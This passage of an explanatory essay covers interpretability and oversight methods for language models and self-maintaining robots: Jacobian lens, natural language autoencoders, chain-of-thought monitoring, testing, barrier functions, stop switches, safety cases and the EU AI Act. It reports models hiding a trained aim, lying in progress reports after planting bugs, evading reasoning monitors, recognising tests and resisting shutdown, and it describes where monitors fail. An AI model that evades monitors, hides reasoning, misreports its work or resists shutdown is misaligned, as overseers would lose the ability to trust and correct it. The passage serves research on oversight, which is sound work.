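Jan Sobotka and colleagues studied that memory more closely in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (2025), which uses sparse representations, in which only a few features are active at once, to identify the circuits responsible for it. Such circuits could explain how the recurrent state keeps information, whereas restoring a whole component shows only that the state keeps it.

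The reference patch replaces a large block of activity without identifying what any part of it represents, so it does not verify an interpretation as the Othello edits did. Yao and colleagues measured changes in the simulator's predictions but not in an agent's behaviour, so their results do not show whether an agent that plans with the simulator would act differently after an edit.

### What a verified reading can predict

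Reading Othello-GPT's internal board lets someone predict which moves the network will treat as legal on the next turn, and editing that board changes them. The Sokoban results extend this to a planned series of moves, as long as the agent keeps to its plan. For the learned simulators, the main comparison covers an edit's effect over eight steps. The evidence on an action's effect covers five steps, and the models often got that effect wrong.

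Self-maintenance takes much longer than eight steps. The survival agent with four needs eats about once every 95 steps. Reading its internal state might reveal that it is heading for food, but nobody has shown that this could predict what it will do after several more meals. The new observations an agent receives as it acts can correct a mistaken expectation, but they could also cancel an edit that an operator made on purpose.

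Methods differ in how well they work outside training conditions. Edits to Othello-GPT worked even on boards that legal play cannot produce, probably because the same local rules decide which moves are legal there. The practical methods in *RolloutFaith* transferred poorly to new episodes and levels of the same games. Of the 90 combinations of method, model and task, 68 did worse on the new material than on the examples used to select their settings, and 25 of those 68 went from helping to doing harm.

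Developers often train several copies of a model and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the prediction may be wrong. Vakalis found that this worked for PreJEPA when the actions resembled those of a trained agent, with a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and error. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, so disagreement gave almost no warning of error in the unfamiliar conditions where an operator would most need it. Vakalis also added a measure of how far the situation was from the training data. This improved the warning slightly for PreJEPA, but the same formula made it slightly worse for TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel.

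Further learning could make a reading out of date even in familiar conditions. Suppose an agent represents low energy as activity along one direction, and a probe measures that direction. If more training turns the direction by an angle $\theta$, the old probe picks up only $\cos\theta$ of the signal, and an edit along the old direction has only $\cos\theta$ of its former effect:

| Change in direction | Share of the signal that the old probe detects |
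|---|---|
| 0° | 100% |
| 30° | 87% |
| 60° | 50% |
| 90° | 0% |
| 120° | −50% |

At 120° the probe reads low when energy is high, and an edit meant to make the agent seek food would make it less likely to. The agent could still behave as before, because training can adjust the later layers to match the new direction.

It is unclear how quickly this happens in practice. The closest evidence comes from Vakalis, who looked for a task-relevant quantity in DreamerV3 at four stages of training. At every stage, a linear probe could read it from the probabilities that the model uses to sample its second state, but not from the sampled state itself or from the recurrent state. The information therefore stayed in the same part of the network, but the directions within that part could still have changed, so a probe trained at one stage might not have worked at another. For a homeostatic agent that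 never stops learning, researchers would have to repeat both the probe and the edit at intervals, even if they saw no reason to in the agent's behaviour.

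## Overseeing deployed systems that are only partly understood

Companies already deploy systems whose internal states they can only partly read. Most of these systems are language models, which do not maintain themselves but can write software, operate computers and work for hours at a time. Their developers read some of a model's internal activity and its written reasoning, test its behaviour, restrict what it can do, and keep the ability to stop it. A self-maintaining machine would need oversight too, but some of these methods depend on language, which many such machines do not use.

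### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which translates a language model's internal activity into words that the model is disposed to say. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network updates the list until the last layer turns it into scores for the next token. Let $h_\ell$ be the list at layer $\ell$. Researchers calculate how a small change to $h_\ell$ at one position $t$ would alter the final layer at that position and every later one, $t'$. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

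$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Leaving aside a rescaling step, multiplying $J_\ell h_\ell$ by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect specific to one context. Suppose a small change along one direction raises the score of "seven" by 0.4 in every prompt, while the same change along another direction raises it by 40 in one prompt out of 1,000 and not at all in the rest. The averages are 0.4 and 0.04, so the lens associates "seven" mainly with the first direction.

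In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones, although the copied sentence showed no sign of the calculation.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for activity that can be made by combining a few of these word directions. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the network's activity, but they strongly influence what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then replaced part of its representation of that item with the matching part for another item. Swapping the part inside J-space, which carried only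 6–7% of the representation's variance, put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

Most of a concept's representation may have almost no effect on what the model reports about the concept, but it may still affect other behaviour. With J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and classified text about as well as before, but its accuracy fell to near zero on questions that required it to silently combine facts. An overseer who reads only J-space would miss much of the processing behind routine behaviour. For instance, when the model continued a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" appeared in the readout only when the model was asked when the events took place.

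The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Some readouts make no sense to people. Gurnee and colleagues still found the lens useful for auditing. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the readout even when the model's behaviour looked ordinary. But they do not consider it sufficient for monitoring, because a harmful behaviour that training had made automatic might bypass J-space.

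They also used the connection between speech and silent reasoning to change a model's behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. They tested it without interruptions, by asking for progress reports on tasks in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training, on a scale where 1 is fully dishonest. It rose to 0.22 when they removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection from the model's activity.

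A homeostatic agent that has no vocabulary could not be trained this way. Researchers could calculate the same kind of matrix to map its internal activity to motor commands, but the readout would list movements. "Turn left" would help an operator predict the agent's next action but would not explain the reason for it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that J-space is verbal partly because a language model can act only by producing tokens. If so, a system that acts with a body may rely on representations of movements and spatial layouts that cannot be described briefly in words. They have not tested this, but it gives the pessimists about self-maintaining machines a more specific reason to expect that words will describe such machines poorly.

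### Turning activity into sentences

Natural language autoencoders describe a language model's internal activity in whole sentences instead of lists of words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the internal activity at one token and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the reconstruction error. Anthropic, where the method was developed, explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what the activity encodes, but researchers can check whether the description contains enough information to recover the activity.

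If $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activity and $\bar h$ the average activity, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give, so the typical distance between the real and reconstructed activity is still about 55% ($\sqrt{0.3}$) as large.

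This score measures how much of a model's activity a second network can recover from the text. It is much higher than J-space's 10%, but it does not mean that people can understand 70% of the activity, because false statements can also help the second network. The descriptions often contain invented details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they check by other means.

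One such hypothesis led researchers to a real fault in the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, and sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers suspected the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

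The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured states that affect behaviour. In a toy task, the user asked for an odd number, but under the system's instructions even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activity, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than an edit that only makes a certain word more likely, because the edited description did not name the answer. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

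A *sparse autoencoder* is an older tool for the same purpose. It represents activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and people or models label each feature by looking at when it is active. The labels can be accurate without explaining the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave both tools to automated auditors investigating a model with a hidden aim. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit the known biases of the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The sparse autoencoder found features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but did not reliably help the auditors discover why the model had those biases. The natural language autoencoder reliably helped them do so, even when they had no access to the training data.

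A feature's label also does not show how strongly the feature affects the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write only that such features "sometimes" have a causal relationship to what the model produces. As with probes, the only way to find out for a particular feature is to change it and measure how the output changes.

The newer method is also impractical for transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes. The method may also miss information that a model cannot put into words. For instance, a model may be unable to describe its own hidden trigger, even though other methods can detect it.

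The reconstruction test would have a more basic problem with a homeostatic agent, because the verbaliser and reconstructor could both use "near" to mean "far" and still rebuild the agent's activity equally well. Swapping the same labels left every prediction unchanged in the earlier example of an agent that smells food. In a language model, both copies start with the ordinary meanings of words, and their first stage of training uses written summaries of the text that produced the activity. A homeostatic agent's network doesn't supply those meanings, so someone would have to describe what the agent sensed and needed in each situation, and those descriptions would use human categories from the start.

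### Reading written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. People can read these steps, or have another model read them, without knowing anything about the network.

Written reasoning is informative because the models partly depend on it. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it produces a token. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing J-space harmed a model's answers to school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly.

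Gizmodo reports that OpenAI says this kind of monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour, and that several of them co-wrote a 2025 paper calling it valuable but "fragile". One reason for caution is that a model needs to write only what helps it finish the task, which may not include what an overseer most wants to know.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text, and it reports that Astra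 violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It still concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

A model that misbehaves less can still have more undetected misbehaviour if monitors catch a smaller share of it. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 90 cases, while a newer one misbehaves 50 times and monitors catch 30. The undetected cases double from 10 to 20. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If those flags relied partly on the models' written reasoning, lower monitorability could account for some of the drop.

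Changes in architecture could reduce the need for models to write down their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs activity through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before each token. The safety experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

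Homeostatic agents with recurrent networks already work in the way those experts fear. Their memory carries results from one step to the next, so they never need to write anything down. A designer could train an agent to report on its own condition and plans, but the agent would not depend on the report as a language model depends on its written reasoning, so the report could be wrong without making the agent any worse at finding food. A robot that used a language model for planning would be easier to monitor, though its written plan would not cover the fast reactions of the network that controls its movement.

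### What passing a test shows

Overseers can test a system without reading it. If a system passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, its failure rate $p$ is unlikely to be high, because a system that failed often would probably have failed at least once. The usual 95% upper limit solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives roughly $p = 3/n$:

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures in 1,000 deliveries a day |
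|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 95 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every 100 days |

Ruling out rare failures therefore takes a very large number of trials. The calculation also assumes that the trials fairly sample the situations the system will meet. Suppose a delivery robot passes 300 trials, but 2% of its real deliveries involve wet leaves on a ramp, which the trials never included. The robot might fail on all of those deliveries, so the upper limit on its overall failure rate is about 3%, not 1%. More trials on dry ramps could not bring that limit below 2%.

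A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6 by reading descriptions of its activity at 50 random points in each transcript. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The figure for real coding sessions was 4%, which came from two conversations about designing tests. The researchers caution that the percentages do not measure how strongly the model believes anything. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing words such as "fake" and "fictional" from a model's activity could bring out harmful behaviour that the test would have missed.

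A homeostatic agent is unlikely to have a concept of being tested, but its testers could easily miss the behavior that matters most, which is how it acts when it needs something. Engineers usually charge a robot and let it cool before a trial, so most of their results would describe a robot that needs nothing. A delivery robot with 5% of its battery left might take a route that it would never take with 90%. If an agent has four needs with ten levels each, testers would have to test every external situation in 10,000 internal conditions to cover all the combinations.

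Testers of homeostatic agents usually know which internal variables the reward depends on and can set them directly, so they can run many trials at low charge or high temperature. This gives them an advantage over testers of language models, who have no such list of variables. The advantage shrinks if the agent keeps learning, because test results describe the agent only as it was when tested. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025), a review of policy on AI systems that act in the physical world, similarly argues that existing rules for robots are poorly suited to highly autonomous, continuously learning systems, because high autonomy and continuous learning both undermine current methods of safety testing.

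### Limits on action and the power to stop

Restrictions on a system's actions can work even if nobody understands its representations. OpenAI runs its most capable models in isolated environments, and in August 2026 it reported that many workloads involving Astra remained paused until they met stricter security requirements. For models that work on long tasks, OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to look more closely. When the company replayed a small set of sessions in which a model had previously misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI chose those sessions because it already knew about the misbehaviour, so the results are weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch kinds nobody has noticed yet.

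Robotics has a mathematical version of such limits, which Perlo and colleagues list among the established tools for verifying a robot's behaviour. A *control barrier function* $b(x)$ measures how far the robot's state $x$ is from danger, for example its distance from the top of a staircase. A separate controller then permits only movements that satisfy

$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, b(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, a robot 2 metres from the stairs may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and one 0.2 metres away at up to 0.1. The permitted speed falls to zero at the edge, so the robot cannot go over it, whatever its network has learned. The guarantee requires an accurate measurement of the distance and motors that respond as expected.

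The designer also has to know about the danger in advance. A barrier at the stairs does not stop the robot from blocking a fire exit. And a self-maintaining machine may have a reason to work against the limit. If its battery is low and the nearest charger is behind a barrier, it would gain from finding a way round, and training would reinforce the use of any gap the designer had overlooked. Designers could avoid much of this by making sure the machine can meet all its needs within the permitted area.

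When limits fail, people need to be able to stop the system in time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This default is sensible because the process stops when staff are unsure, even if nobody can explain the model's behaviour. But a robot that takes one action per second would take 1,800 actions in that time, so a machine that can injure people needs a much faster stop.

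Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests. As the earlier shutdown calculation showed, whether a homeostatic agent would have a reason to resist depends on its reward. A switch that cuts power to the motors directly is therefore safer than a stop command that the agent's network has to carry out.

It seems that overseers can also stop a self-maintaining machine by withholding what it needs. Hossaini's proposed limits on machines that take energy from their surroundings would help to preserve this option. But it is slow, because a robot with eight hours of charge can keep working for up to eight hours after someone locks it out of its charger. As its charge runs down, its behaviour is also likely to be least tested and its incentive to find another source of power greatest.

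### Making the case for safety

A developer that relies on several imperfect safeguards needs to show that together they are enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for the most advanced AI systems, in decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it. Training is part of development, so a developer might have to make its case before a training run.

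OpenAI applied similar reasoning to training in August 2026. It held its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company was strengthening its safeguards after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early evidence that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

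The hold made the run wait for evidence instead of letting it continue until somebody found a problem. A safety case would also require the developer to explain how the evidence supports the conclusion, so that others could look for gaps. For example, a case for the delivery robot might claim that it will not injure anyone on a staircase, because a monitor misses only 10% of dangerous approaches and the stair barrier fails only 5% of the time. If the two fail independently, both fail in $0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%$ of dangerous approaches. But both might rely on the same distance sensor. If every barrier failure came from a sensor fault that also made the monitor miss the approach, both would fail in 5% of dangerous approaches, ten times as often.

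This argument does not depend on reading the robot's network, so it would still hold if the network's categories turned out to have no human equivalent. But it covers only the harms and surroundings specified in it. A case based on internal evidence, such as evidence that the robot has no plan to reach the stairs, could in principle cover more situations. It would need a method that reliably finds such plans, and neither the Jacobian lens nor natural language autoencoders can yet guarantee that for language models. If the machine keeps learning, the developer would also have to state how much it can change before a new case is required.

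### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns parts of this oversight into legal duties for *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and some AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and set new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

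Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limitations, its accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm.

Article 14 is about human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of a system must be able to:

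- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

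Both articles concern the system's output, capacities and operation. Neither requires anyone to understand its internal representations, so a system with unreadable representations could probably comply if people knew its behaviour well enough. The delivery robot's operator would need to know that the robot slows down on surfaces that heat its motors, but not which units in its network represent those surfaces. The duties do not apply yet, so no regulator has had to decide how much understanding is enough.

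Unreadable representations could still make compliance harder. An overseer has to know what normal behaviour looks like to notice an anomaly. If nobody knows that the robot groups wet carpet with gravel, the overseer will mistake a stop on wet carpet for a fault, and may mistake a real fault for normal behaviour. Providers would also struggle to list the foreseeable circumstances in which such a robot could cause harm. If the robot had learned to avoid its off switch, that would be a problem under Article 14 however well people understood its network.

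A safe state is unusually hard to provide for a machine that maintains itself, because stopping the machine can also stop the maintenance. If one switch turns off both the motors and the fan that cools them, a hot robot may get hotter after it stops. Designers could avoid this by putting the fan on a separate circuit. A technician can disconnect living neurons in a dish from the game at once, but cannot switch them off and restart them later, so someone still has to feed them.

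It is not always clear which rules apply to a robot. Perlo and colleagues, writing before the amendment, found that overlap between the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules made the requirements confusing. They recommend mandatory testing and certification for AI systems that act in the physical world, and clearer rules on who is liable when one causes harm.
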